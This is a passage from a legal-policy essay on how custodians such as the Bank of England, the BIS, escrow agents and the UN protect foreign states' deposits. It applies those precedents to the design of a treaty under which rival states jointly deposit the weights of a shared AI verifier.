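The Maduro Board relied on ten judgments of the Venezuelan tribunal. In July 2022, in the High Court case *Deutsche Bank v Venezuela*, Mrs Justice Cockerill refused to recognise them. According to the law firm WFW, she held that English rules on foreign judgments did not permit recognition because Guaidó had not been a party to the Venezuelan proceedings.

The Guaidó Board still did not receive the gold. Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) reports that the judge let the Maduro Board appeal and refused the declarations the Guaidó Board wanted.

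Guaidó's interim government, which had appointed the winning board, disbanded on 5 January 2023. Britain withdrew its recognition of him without recognising Maduro in his place.

In *Deutsche Bank AG* (2023), decided on 30 June, the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal to recognise the Venezuelan judgments. Macfarlanes' *Court of Appeal upholds application of one voice principle* (2023) explains that a change in the British government's position does not apply retroactively, so what Guaidó did while Britain recognised him still counted as an act of state. The ruling left the High Court to decide who could instruct the Bank from then on, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*.

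The ruling may not be a reliable guide to other disputes. The barrister Prager (2023), in *Should the Judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be Recognised*, stresses that its circumstances were highly unusual. Governments rarely recognise a president who does not control his country, and it is rarer still for that president to appoint a second board to a central bank with billions of dollars abroad.

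In July 2023 the High Court allowed a creditor, Deutsche Bank, to receive payments from the money that the receivers were holding. Stephenson Harwood's *Central Bank of Venezuela waives state immunity* (2023) reports that the court found that state immunity did not prevent this. The dispute between the boards thus kept the owner from using its money but did not fully protect that money from others.

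### Whether judges should follow the foreign ministry

Lord Lloyd-Jones defends the one-voice doctrine on the ground that ministers decide whom Britain recognises, so a judge who needs to know has no better source than the government. If judges looked elsewhere, Britain could be dealing with one president while its courts handed his country's money to another. In a 1924 case about the Malay state of Kelantan, Lord Carson thought it hard to see how else courts could settle such questions "without creating chaos and confusion".

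The alternatives are also unattractive. An English judge could try to decide who is president under Venezuelan constitutional law, a question on which Venezuela's parliament and highest court disagree. The judge could instead ask who controls the country, but that test would let the leaders of a successful coup quickly empty the country's accounts abroad.

However, the Kelantan case shows how far the doctrine can depart from the facts. The British government certified that Kelantan was independent, but the documents it enclosed showed that the sultan had agreed to conduct foreign relations only through Britain and to follow a British adviser on nearly everything else. The House of Lords accepted the certificate anyway. Lord Carson admitted that he would have had great difficulty reaching the same conclusion from the documents.

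The Maduro Board similarly argued that Maduro exercised all the powers of a president in practice and that Guaidó never had. The Guaidó Board accepted that Maduro had at least some effective control but said this was irrelevant, which was correct under the Supreme Court's approach.

British policy on recognition had changed too. In 1951 the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that recognition should depend on control of territory, not on whether Britain approved of a regime. Hunt did the reverse in his statement, recognising the man Britain considered legitimate and calling for an end to the government in control. The statement may have been good foreign policy, but it also determined the outcome of a contract claim between a bank and its customer, and the losing side could not offer evidence against it.

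In a 2017 case, Lord Neuberger was not convinced that the act of state doctrine should require English courts to uphold a foreign government's act that was unlawful under that government's own law. In the gold case, the Supreme Court partly met his concern by allowing an exception for acts annulled by foreign courts. But its restriction on those courts' judgments made the exception hard to use in a dispute over the presidency, because a court that sides with one claimant will usually say that the other is not president.

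The doctrine is easier to justify from the host's point of view than from a depositor's. It keeps British policy consistent, but this helps a depositor only while the policy lasts. It was also slow to apply, since the parties needed almost three years to establish what Hunt's statement meant. A year after the Supreme Court ruled, Guaidó's government no longer existed.

### After Maduro's capture

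US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York, where he remains in custody. His deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and began to repair relations with Washington. Days after the capture, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, said that Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan government. Padinger reports that when an MP asked about the gold, Cooper replied that the Bank "must make decisions independently" but that Britain's principles centred on stability and a transition to democracy.

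The Bank's independence is of limited use here, because a statement by Cooper's ministry can determine whose instructions the Bank must follow. If ministers make no formal statement, a court will look at the facts. In a 1992 case, Mr Justice Hobhouse refused to release the proceeds of a rice cargo to an interim government of Somalia that controlled little of the country. Rodríguez would probably do better on that test, since she runs the state and the United States deals with her. But courts treat a formal statement of non-recognition as conclusive, so the British government could prevent a court from considering the facts.

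Pressure to release the gold grew after two earthquakes in June 2026 killed thousands of people and did damage equivalent to 6% of Venezuela's annual output. Rodríguez asked for the gold to pay for reconstruction, including in a letter to King Charles. In August, after two weeks of talks brokered by the United States, her government and the opposition agreed to seek the gold together, according to Euronews.

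A joint request removes most of the original difficulty, because if both boards signed the same instruction, neither could easily claim later that the Bank had obeyed the wrong one. In September the Financial Times reported that Venezuela was close to a deal to move the gold to New York. The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York* adds that the gold could then support government borrowing. Venezuela would still depend on a host, in this case the United States, whose forces had captured its president that January.

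The government and the National Assembly elected in 2015 continued their joint effort in October by naming six people to press Britain for the gold (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Forms Gold Panel of 6 for London*, 2026). On 28 October Rodríguez publicly demanded its return, saying "Enough with the excuses" (AFP, in the Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). She told her foreign ministry and attorney general to start the necessary procedures (De La Cruz, *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*, 2026). No later developments are known, including any change in Britain's position.

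### A depositor of weights with two governments

Doubt about who represented the owner was enough to keep the gold in the vault, without anyone having to seize it or confiscate title to it. Immunity and inviolability would not have removed that doubt, because they do not settle which of two people represents the owner.

Suppose states A and B leave the weights of a shared verifier with a custodian in a third country. The verifier can run only if each state supplies its part of a decryption key. The custodian may release a readable copy only if representatives of both states sign.

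A then holds a disputed election. The president keeps the capital, the army and A's part of the key, while the speaker of parliament flees abroad and claims the presidency. Each writes to the custodian, naming a different person as A's representative. The president's representative wants the checks to continue, but the speaker's representative wants to stop them and send a copy of the weights to the host state for safekeeping.

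If the host recognises the speaker and its courts follow the English rules, the speaker's representative signs for A. B might also sign, especially if the host offers to share the copy, since B could then privately test disguised violations on it. A's supreme court could object, but the host's courts would disregard any judgment based on the view that the speaker is not president.

The key gives A some protection, because recognition cannot give the speaker the president's part of it. However, any sensible custodian has a procedure for replacing lost keys, and the speaker's representative would say that the president had stolen A's part and ask for a replacement. If the custodian agreed, the host could obtain a readable copy without entering the building. Two years later the host might withdraw recognition from the speaker, as Britain did from Guaidó. Under the 2023 ruling, the speaker's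 appointment of the representative would still count as valid for the period of recognition, and nobody could recall the copy.

If the host recognised neither leader, the custodian would probably do what the Bank of England did and wait for a court. The weights would stay secret, but the checks would stop just when B most wanted to know who controlled A's data centres. Venezuela's gold doubled in value during the wait, but a verifier left unused for seven years would be obsolete.

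A custodian with full immunity might have no court to ask, unless it waived that immunity or the depositors had agreed on a tribunal. Without one, it would have to choose a representative itself or apply an existing treaty rule on who may give instructions. Until someone resolved the dispute, its safest course would be to continue the checks that both states had approved before the election and refuse any request to copy, change or delete the weights. This would work only while A's president kept supplying the key.

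## The Bank for International Settlements and its immunity for deposits

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel holds other states' property under a treaty, whereas Euroclear and the Bank of England hold it under ordinary law, which their governments can change. Six governments agreed with Switzerland in 1930 to set up the BIS to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. The reparations ended two years later, but the bank survived as a banker to central banks and a meeting place for their governors. It now has 63 central banks as members, and its *Annual Report* for 2024/25 shows record currency deposits.

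In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland promised to grant the bank a charter with the force of law and not to repeal or amend it without the other signatories' agreement. The bank's statutes prevail over any conflicting Swiss law, present or future, and an international tribunal settles disputes between the bank and the Swiss government. Switzerland therefore cannot lawfully do as the EU did with the Russian reserves and switch to a more convenient legal basis.

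### What the treaty texts protect

Paragraph 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) protects the bank's own property and "all deposits and other funds entrusted to it". The word "entrusted" makes the protection depend on the act of deposit, so deposits stay protected even if the depositor owes money to others or has quarrelled with the Swiss government.

The immunity applies "in time of peace and in time of war". Britain had accepted the same immunities in a companion agreement but abandoned them within days of declaring war on Germany in September 1939. The Treasury told the Bank of England to consult it before carrying out any BIS order, and not to act on one that might benefit the enemy. According to the Bank of England's internal history of the period, its governor, Montagu Norman, objected in writing that the decision contradicted the usual reading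 of the treaty and would suggest that Britain ignored international agreements when it suited.

The paragraph then forbids measures such as "expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation" and "any other similar measures". It does not name freezes, but the last phrase could cover them, because a freeze has much the same effect on a depositor as a seizure. But governments that wanted to freeze a deposit would reply, as they did over the Russian reserves, that the owner keeps its title. The paragraph also forbids any "prohibition or restriction of gold or currency export or import". Without those words, a host could trap a deposit without seizing it, by refusing an export permit.

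In the Brussels Protocol of 1936, the governments conceded that the paragraph's 1930 wording expressed their intention "only imperfectly" (*Protokół o interpretacji artykułu X układu z Niemcami*, published in Poland's official gazette, Dziennik Ustaw, 1938). They extended the immunity to bullion, securities, precious objects and anything else that banks normally accept for deposit. They also extended it to property that another institution holds on the BIS's behalf, which mattered because the BIS kept much of its customers' gold in other central banks' vaults. Sixteen governments signed, and the BIS's *Overview* notes that many more have joined since.

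The 1987 headquarters agreement between the BIS and Switzerland is more precise about enforcement than the charter. Article 4 rules out seizing, attaching or blocking deposits, wherever they are and whoever holds them. "Blocking" is closer to a freeze than anything in the charter, but the agreement lists it as an example of a measure to enforce or secure a claim. A government could therefore argue that a sanctions order is not such a measure.

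Article 4 allows a measure against the deposits only if the bank consents in advance. It does not also require the depositor's consent.

Deposits at the BIS are better protected from legal claims than the bank's own assets. Giovanoli, who was the bank's legal adviser when he wrote *The Role of the Bank for International Settlements in International Monetary Cooperation* in 1989, explains that creditors can pursue the bank's own assets in ordinary courts because other banks would otherwise hesitate to do business with it.

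### The Argentine creditors

Argentina stopped paying its bondholders in 2001, and some of them sued. According to Letters Blogatory's *Cases of the Day*, Argentina's central bank began moving more than $2 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to the BIS in autumn 2005. One purpose was to put the reserves in "more protective jurisdictions", out of the creditors' reach.

Two Cayman Islands investment funds, NML Capital and EM Limited, had New York judgments against Argentina for $284 million and $724 million plus interest, and tried to collect from Argentine assets at the BIS in Basel. On 5 November 2009 a Basel judge ordered the attachment of those assets for a little over 1 billion Swiss francs in total, and the local debt office told the bank to stop payments. The BIS invoked its immunity, and the Swiss foreign ministry supported it. In April 2010 the debt office's supervisory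 authority declared both orders void.

The funds appealed and lost on 12 July 2010. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court began its reasoning in *136 III 379* (2010) with the wording of the headquarters agreement, under which nobody may attach deposits without the bank's express prior consent. The BIS had never given that consent, so the Basel judge had lacked the power to make the orders.

The funds argued that an international organization has immunity only so that it can do its job, and that sheltering a defaulting state was not part of the BIS's job. The court replied that the BIS exists to take deposits from central banks. Attaching billions in reserves would damage it far more than attaching staff wages had damaged the organizations in the cases the funds cited.

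They also accused Argentina of abusing the immunity, but the judges declined to decide whether it had. The judges said an organization would lose its independence if national courts could rule on which of its activities were necessary and which were abusive. The organization's own view of its immunity therefore binds a national judge. Under the headquarters agreement, the bank and the Swiss authorities deal with suspected abuse together, and a tribunal can settle any disagreement between them.

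The hardest objection for the Swiss court concerned the right of access to a judge under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights had held in 1999 that immunity is easier to justify if claimants have a reasonable alternative. The Swiss judges accepted that the funds had no independent body to turn to and could only ask the Swiss government to raise the matter with the BIS. They upheld the immunity anyway, because the BIS could not serve as a hub for central bank payments if Swiss courts reviewed its customers' deposits.

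The funds asked the government to intervene, but the foreign ministry refused. Two courts declined to hear the case because it was mainly a matter of foreign relations, and the Swiss Federal Council (2012), the country's government, rejected the final appeal on 17 October 2012. It found no sign that anyone had used the immunity for anything other than its intended purpose, and said that Swiss authorities had no standing to judge how Argentina invested its reserves. *Enforcement against State Assets and Execution of ICSID Awards in Switzerland* describes two later rulings in which the Supreme Court repeated that state assets entrusted to an international organization have absolute immunity.

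This is good evidence that a well-drafted treaty can protect deposits from private creditors, even ones with valid judgments and a sympathetic story. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would restrain a hostile host state, because the depositor, the custodian, the foreign ministry and the courts all wanted the same outcome, and Switzerland had good reason to keep the BIS and its customers content.

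### Czechoslovak gold in 1939

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Six days later, the BIS asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from one BIS account in London to another. Bank of England staff were fairly sure the first account belonged to the Czechoslovak national bank and believed the second belonged to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. They made the transfer that day. Within ten days the Reichsbank had disposed of the gold, sending about £4 million of it to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and selling the rest in London.

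The BIS had acted on an order from its customer, the Czechoslovak bank. The BIS now says the order "later transpired" to have been given under duress. A press article reposted by CIBUK describes armed soldiers in Prague threatening to kill the bank's directors unless they signed two orders. The first concerned 23.1 tonnes of gold held through the BIS. The second went directly to the Bank of England, where Czechoslovakia also kept gold in its own name. Britain blocked Czechoslovak accounts that month, so the gold held directly stayed in London.

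Czechoslovakia thus lost the gold that had treaty protection. In June, the chancellor of the exchequer told Parliament that the agreements of 1930 and 1936 prevented the government from stopping the transfer "by way of legislation or otherwise". As its drafters had intended, the immunity kept a government from interfering with a BIS deposit. The treaty makes no exception for a government that is trying to protect the depositor, as Britain was.

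The immunity did not restrain the bank's own directors. Norman sat on the BIS board, and another Englishman, Otto Niemeyer, chaired it. On 22 March the governor of the Bank of France proposed that they protest together and ask the BIS president to transfer no more Czechoslovak assets until the board next met. Most of the London gold had changed accounts the day before, but the Reichsbank had not yet disposed of all of it. Norman refused because he thought it "wrong and dangerous" for directors to press the president for political reasons.

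Norman had a point, because a bank that examines the politics behind every order will soon lose its neutrality. Nor had a rival board sent conflicting instructions, as one later did over Venezuela's gold. But everyone in Basel knew who controlled Prague, and a delay of some weeks would have done a genuine customer little harm. Seven months later, with Britain at war, the British government agreed to instruct both men to protest against a transfer of Czechoslovak gold in Amsterdam and Bern, provided the French directors joined in.

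Michalek, in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, puts Czechoslovakia's total gold losses in 1939 and 1940 at more than 45 tonnes. The Allies recognised its claim to a share of the gold they recovered from Germany, but American pressure delayed delivery until 1982.

### Russia's suspension in 2022

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Bank of Russia from all its services and meetings. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone circumvent them, according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine's *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services* adds that the decision followed an appeal from the National Bank to the BIS.

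It is unclear whether any sanctions applied to accounts at the BIS. RegTech Africa's *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements* reports that economists had been unsure. Switzerland had adopted most of the EU's measures, but the charter and the headquarters agreement gave the bank a strong argument that the Swiss government could not enforce those measures against its deposits. The BIS chose to comply rather than use that argument. This did not breach the immunity, because the immunity belongs to the bank.

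Even if the BIS had resisted the sanctions, Russia might not have benefited much. A central bank with a currency deposit in Basel has a claim on the BIS, which invests most of its deposits with commercial banks and in government securities, as Giovanoli describes. The BIS can pay out dollars or euros only through other banks, which lack its immunity and had to obey the sanctions whatever it decided.

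The bank's constitution also made it unlikely to resist. Only central banks vote at its general meetings, and the founders' central banks (Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States) have a right to seats on the board. All six countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. Article 19 of the statutes, printed in the BIS's *Textes fondamentaux* (2019), also lets a central bank veto BIS operations in its own currency or market, though the veto normally cannot stop the BIS from withdrawing money already placed there.

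The immunity is a promise that states made to the BIS. It binds Switzerland, its courts and the other governments that signed, but it does not oblige the bank to obey a depositor or to resist its own members. A depositor's protection from the custodian itself depends on the deposit contract, the statutes and the membership of the board. The headquarters agreement helps a little by letting customers sue the BIS over banking transactions unless they have agreed to arbitrate. The Bank of Russia has sued Euroclear and the EU, but is not known to have sued the BIS.

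### The charter's words applied to weights

The BIS texts were written with gold and money in mind, and only some of their wording would work for the weights of a shared verifier.

| Wording for the BIS | Effect if applied to weights |
|---|---|
| Deposits "entrusted to it" | Works well, because it protects property that the custodian does not own. "Funds" would have to go. |
| "In time of peace and in time of war" | Carries over unchanged, although Britain disregarded it in 1939. |
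| Seizure, requisition, confiscation, expropriation | Covers taking the machines or the only copy of the file. A host that copied the file could say it had taken nothing. |
| No restriction on "gold or currency export" | Gives no right to send data abroad. A host could apply its export controls on AI technology. |
| "Any other similar measures" | Probably covers a freeze. An order to disclose the file, or the refusal of an operating licence, is much less similar to a seizure. |
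| Objects that banks normally accept for deposit | Might cover a sealed disk in a vault, but hardly a model running on a server. |
| Property that others hold for the bank | Useful for backups, since it would protect a copy in another institution's data centre in any signatory state. |

The largest gap in paragraph 10 is that it does not protect secrecy. Inspecting gold does not harm it, so the drafters had no reason to forbid inspection or copying. If a treaty on AI weights used the wording of paragraph 10 unchanged, a host state could copy the weights and still argue that it had complied.

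Newer BIS agreements have better wording for data. The bank opened a technology office in London in 2021, and the *Host Country Agreement between the Bank for International Settlements and the Government* makes its archives inviolable, including computer programs and electronic data held in connection with its work. The bank may use encryption, move data in and out of the country without restriction, and operate without a licence where its official work requires it. The agreement also bars freezes of the bank's assets "by executive, judicial or legislative action", contrary to the claim that immunity restrains only courts.

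But the British government kept two exceptions. The bank's dealings with other institutions must comply with British sanctions, and nothing in the agreement limits the government's right to apply "all appropriate safeguards" for national security. If the government applies them, it must contact the BIS at once to work out how to protect the bank's interests, but the agreement does not require the bank's consent. Such a clause is tolerable for a technology office, but a verifier that reads the secrets of rival states is always a national security matter, so the exception could leave it with little protection.

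The structure of the 1930 convention would be easier to adapt to AI weights than its wording. Under the convention, Switzerland cannot change the bank's charter alone. A similar promise to both depositors would stop a host state from using new legislation to escape an agreement on weights. The depositors would also need to remove the custodian's power to waive immunity, or at least require their own consent to any waiver.

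Control of the custodian is harder to settle. In 1939 the BIS obeyed an order that it should have questioned, and in 2022 it turned away a customer whose deposits the treaty protected. Giving the custodian more discretion would have helped Czechoslovakia, but it would also let a board dominated by one side's allies shut out the other side. Giving two rivals equal votes would prevent that but cause deadlock whenever they disagreed. It would be safer to agree in advance on a narrow rule under which the custodian could hold any order to release or alter the weights for a fixed period and tell both depositors. Thirty days would have been long enough for the BIS to learn how the Reichsbank had obtained the signatures from Prague.

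## Iranian money held in escrow by third states

In escrow, two parties that distrust each other leave an asset with a third, which must hand it over when an agreed event happens. Iran and the United States have twice used other countries to hold Iranian money on such terms. In January 1981, almost $8 billion reached an account at the Bank of England, American hostages left Iran, and most of the money left the account within hours. In September 2023, about $6 billion went from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner swap. The prisoners went home, but the money was still in Qatar in July 2026.

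### The exchange of January 1981

After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets under US jurisdiction or control. Algeria carried proposals between the two governments and on 19 January 1981 issued the final terms in its own name as the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). The declaration and its companion texts are known as the Algiers Accords.

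Neither government wanted to perform first, since the other might then keep both the hostages and the money. The Accords set out four steps:

1. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sold Iran's US government bonds and sent the proceeds to the Bank of England with Iran's gold. Foreign branches of American banks gave up their Iranian deposits too. All of it went into accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank.
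2. When the accounts held $7.955 billion, including 1.6 million ounces of gold, Algeria's central bank notified the governments, and Iran had to let the 52 hostages leave immediately.
3. The Algerian government certified to its central bank that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank told the Bank of England whom to pay.

Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but the hostages left within the 72 hours, the payments still went ahead. If they did not leave in time, or if Iran withdrew, the assets returned to the United States.

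The United States moved the assets on 20 January, according to a 1986 award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the Accords created. The hostages flew out the same day, minutes after Ronald Reagan succeeded Carter. Iran immediately received about $2.87 billion, or 36% of the total. Another $3.667 billion went to New York to repay loans from banking syndicates, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other debts to American banks.

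The Bank of England had almost nothing to decide because it took instructions only from Algeria's central bank. The New York Fed promised to cover the Bank of England's losses and expenses. Changing the escrow agreement required the written consent of all four signatories: the US government, the New York Fed and the central banks of Iran and Algeria. Because the account was in Algeria's name, a dispute over who governed Iran would have mattered only once money was due to Iran itself. A dispute of that kind later blocked access to Venezuela's gold at the same bank.

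### The Security Account in the Netherlands

Iran also had deposits at banks inside the United States, where American companies were suing it. The US government agreed to end those lawsuits and send the claims to the new tribunal in The Hague. As the banks released the deposits, half went to Iran and half to a Security Account that would pay successful claimants. Once the account reached $1 billion, Iran received the rest of the deposits. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up to that level. The account was to stay open until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award, and Iran would then get what was left.

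Iran and the United States each appoint three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. A winner can enforce an award against either government in any country's courts, subject to that country's law. *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal* (Schwebel and Teitelbaum, 2017) reports more than 3,900 completed cases, though several very large claims between the two states were still pending at the time.

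The Dutch central bank took charge of the depositary, which again held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Netherlands made its promises as host in a treaty with the United States, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981). Creditors may not attach the funds in either country, even if the depositary has placed them with another bank. The Dutch central bank and the depositary are immune from lawsuits over their handling of the account, and neither country will enforce a foreign judgment against them over this. The depositary may not invest the money in the United States or Iran. Algeria requested protection for its own central bank in separate notes, printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981).

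The treaty thus restrains one of the two adversaries as well as the host. A host agreement for weights could do the same if the depositors signed it and promised that their own courts would not act against the custodian. However, the Dutch text bars attachment but does not mention a freeze by ministers, the measure the EU later used against Russia.

In 1982, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal made the replenishment rule easier to follow by letting Iran use the account's interest for top-ups. The United States asked the tribunal to order Iran to refill the account, and in December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken the rule by not keeping the balance at $500 million. A later case before the tribunal concerned the same duty.

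The tribunal has also ruled against the United States. In October 2023 Iran said Washington had paid it $43 million in a case about Iranian property it never received under the Accords, according to Otagh Iran Online's *Iran receives $43 mln in damages from US government* (2023). That month, Iran also lost access to its money in Qatar.

### The $6 billion in Qatar

South Korea owed the money for Iranian oil. The law firm Katten notes that the money sat in a restricted account there, although US law had not frozen it. South Korea wanted to get rid of it to avoid further political pressure, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026). Qatar mediated a deal under which the money moved to restricted accounts in Doha in September 2023, and the US and Iran each released five prisoners.

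Iran could use the money only for food, agricultural goods, medicine and medical devices. None of it could go to Iran's government or to Iranian companies, according to Katten. The US Treasury would oversee the payments to approved vendors, Hafezi (2026) reports for Reuters. So although Iran owned the money and Qatar held it, the United States could stop it from being spent.

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the transfer. Within days, American media reported that US and Qatari officials had agreed to block all payments for the time being. Neither government published the terms. Iran's mission to the United Nations replied that the United States could not go back on the deal and that the money belonged to the Iranian people.

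The New Arab calls this a freeze "in practice". The US Treasury only had to withhold its approval, so no court or ministry had to issue an order that Iran could challenge. A year later, the accounts were still closed. *Iran Reaches 'Good Understanding' With Qatar on $6 Billion of Frozen Assets* (2024), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, claimed a "good understanding" with Qatar about the money, while American officials maintained that they could still block it.

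The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the money became part of the ceasefire negotiations. By May, Iran wanted $24 billion of its frozen funds, half of it upfront, according to The National (2026). In a memorandum of 17 June, the United States agreed to make frozen Iranian assets available, but L'Orient Today (2026) found it unclear how or when this would happen.

The two governments also disagreed about who would control the spending. Vice President JD Vance said the United States and Qatar "have approval over that process", while Iran's foreign ministry said Tehran alone would decide (Aaj News, *Iran to use frozen Qatar funds to buy essential goods*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department would oversee the funds from Doha (Annahar, *US Treasury to Monitor Frozen Iranian Funds from Doha, Says Bessent*, 2026).

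On 29 June Pezeshkian announced that the $6 billion would return to Iran. A US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Qatar planned to release it for purchases of American food. The next day a Qatari spokesman said that none of it had gone to Tehran. The accounts were still closed in early July, and the memorandum expired on 17 August without an extension, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) reports that President Trump then announced further economic pressure on Iran.

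Qatar describes itself as a mediator that only carries out what both sides agree. This policy favours whichever side wants the money to stay where it is, even though it sounds neutral. Requiring both depositors' consent is sensible for releasing a copy of the weights, because the safe outcome of a disagreement is that nothing leaves. It is a poor rule for each routine check, because either state could stop verification by staying silent. The depositors would do better to authorise checks for a long period in advance and require both signatures to stop them.

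### Why the outcomes differed

Speed explains some of the difference. The Bank of England held most of the money for only hours, which left little time for a new crisis. The Qatari money was to be released one purchase at a time, and a crisis came before Iran could spend it. But a slow arrangement can work: the Security Account was still operating two decades after it opened, despite long periods of hostility. Depositors of weights should study the Security Account more closely than the hostage exchange, because a verifier is useful only if it stays with the custodian for years. They could still require the custodian to delete the weights within days after the agreement expires.

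The release conditions differed more. Anyone could tell whether 52 named people had left Iran, and Algeria, a neutral party, certified that they had. The Security Account paid out on a tribunal's awards, which are equally easy to recognise. The prisoner swap in the 2023 deal was also easy to observe, and it worked. After that, access to the money depended on American approval, and by 2026 the conditions were so vague that a government could always claim they were unmet because talks were going badly. According to the US side in Axios' *U.S. and Iran reach deal to extend ceasefire and open strait* (2026), access to frozen funds under the June memorandum would depend on progress on the nuclear issue. The New Arab reports that Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman likewise tied the release of the $6 billion to progress in negotiations between Washington and Tehran.

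An agreement on weights should therefore not make access depend on whether a state is complying, since the verifier's job is to determine that. The custodian could instead act on a fixed date, on a document signed by both depositors, or on a ruling by a named tribunal.

The best explanation for these outcomes is what each side still needed from the other. In January 1981 the United States wanted its hostages back and Iran wanted its money. After the hostages left, American companies still needed the tribunal to collect on their claims, and Iran was still waiting for its deposits in American banks. The Reagan administration reviewed the deal and decided to honour it. In 2023 the United States got its citizens back at the start and needed nothing more from the account, so it had little to lose by blocking it. Iran's later conduct in The Hague also fits this explanation. By 2000 the tribunal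 had decided most of the private American claims, and Iran had little to gain from refilling an account that paid its opponents.

The same problem returned in 2026, when, according to RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One; The US-Iran Memorandum Risks Permanent Crisis*, Washington wanted nuclear commitments from Iran before granting economic relief and Tehran wanted the relief first. Escrow can solve that problem only if each side would lose something by abandoning the deal. The account in Doha held only Iranian money, so the United States had nothing in it to lose.

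Two rivals that share a verifier would both need it for as long as each wanted to check the other. But one could come to need it less if it decided to cheat or found another way to watch its rival. The custodian could release verdicts only in pairs, so that a state that blocked checks on itself would receive none on its rival. Each depositor could also post a bond in a third country, with a top-up rule like Iran's, and lose part of it for every month it obstructed the checks. Iran's record suggests the bond should be large from the start, because later top-ups are hard to enforce.

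The host state's dependence on one party matters most when that party no longer needs the deal. The largest American military base in the Middle East is in Qatar, and Qatari banks need access to dollars. Paying Iran against Washington's wishes could have cost Qatar far more than $6 billion. Iran had less to offer Qatar, but it could also harm it. The Associated Press's *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) notes that Iran had attacked a tanker full of Qatari crude oil the weekend before Pezeshkian announced the release.

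Britain and the Netherlands were American allies as well, so dependence on the United States did not by itself make an escrow fail. But neither had to defy Washington in 1981, because the United States wanted both arrangements to work. Nobody knows what the Bank of England would have done if Reagan had asked it to keep the money after Algeria's certificate arrived. The Accords at least made such a request awkward, because the money was in London while the authority to release it was in Algiers. A custodian of weights could use the same division by keeping its servers in one country and the body that instructs them in another, preferably one that neither depositor can easily punish. This would not protect the weights' secrecy, since the country with the servers could still try to copy them.

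A host can also acquire a claim against a depositor. In June 2026 the Trump administration looked for ways to use frozen Iranian assets to repair war damage in the Gulf states, according to Fortune (2026). US law has historically limited such seizures (RANE, 2026), and Al-Monitor's *Bessent says Iran's frozen assets will pay for Gulf damage, Hormuz tolls* (2026) reports that only about $2 billion of an estimated $100 billion worldwide is within American reach. Still, Qatar is a Gulf state, so such a plan could have given it a claim on the Iranian money it held. A host agreement for weights should forbid the host to withhold or use them to satisfy any claim against a depositor, including one for war damage.

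## United Nations rules on premises and archives, and the UNRWA compound in East Jerusalem

International organizations hold files that governments would like to read, whereas secrecy matters little to owners of gold or reserves. Since 1946, the United Nations has had treaty rules protecting its buildings, property and papers from the countries where it works, and most later organizations have copied them. A custodian of weights would probably start from the same text. Israel's seizure and demolition of a UN compound in East Jerusalem in 2025 and 2026 severely tests those rules.

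### Article II of the 1946 Convention

The UN Charter gives the organization whatever privileges and immunities its purposes require. The United Nations (1946) set out the details in the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which 162 states have joined. Besides giving the UN immunity from lawsuits, Article II protects:

- premises, which "shall be inviolable";
- property and assets, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", which no ministry, court or parliament may search, requisition, confiscate, expropriate or interfere with in any other way;
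- archives, "and in general all documents belonging to it or held by it", which are inviolable wherever they are.

The property clause protects a custodian better than the 1930 charter of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), because a freeze is plainly a form of interference, even when a minister or a parliament orders it.

Other clauses let the UN communicate in code and exempt it from export restrictions on "articles" for its official use. The drafters presumably had physical goods in mind, so it is unclear whether a file sent over a network would count as an article. The Convention has no withdrawal clause and binds a state for as long as the state belongs to the UN, unless a revised convention replaces it.

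### Why a new organization needs its own treaty

These protections apply to the UN and its organs. A related 1947 convention, which appears in UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series*, covers specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization and any other body formally linked to the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. Two rivals could not bring a custodian under that convention by themselves. They would need an agreement with the UN, and each state would then decide whether to apply the convention to the new agency.

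The UN General Assembly could instead create the custodian as one of its own organs. The 1946 Convention would then apply from the first day, but 193 states would control the custodian's mandate and the Secretary-General could waive its immunity. Depositors who each want a veto over the weights are unlikely to accept that.

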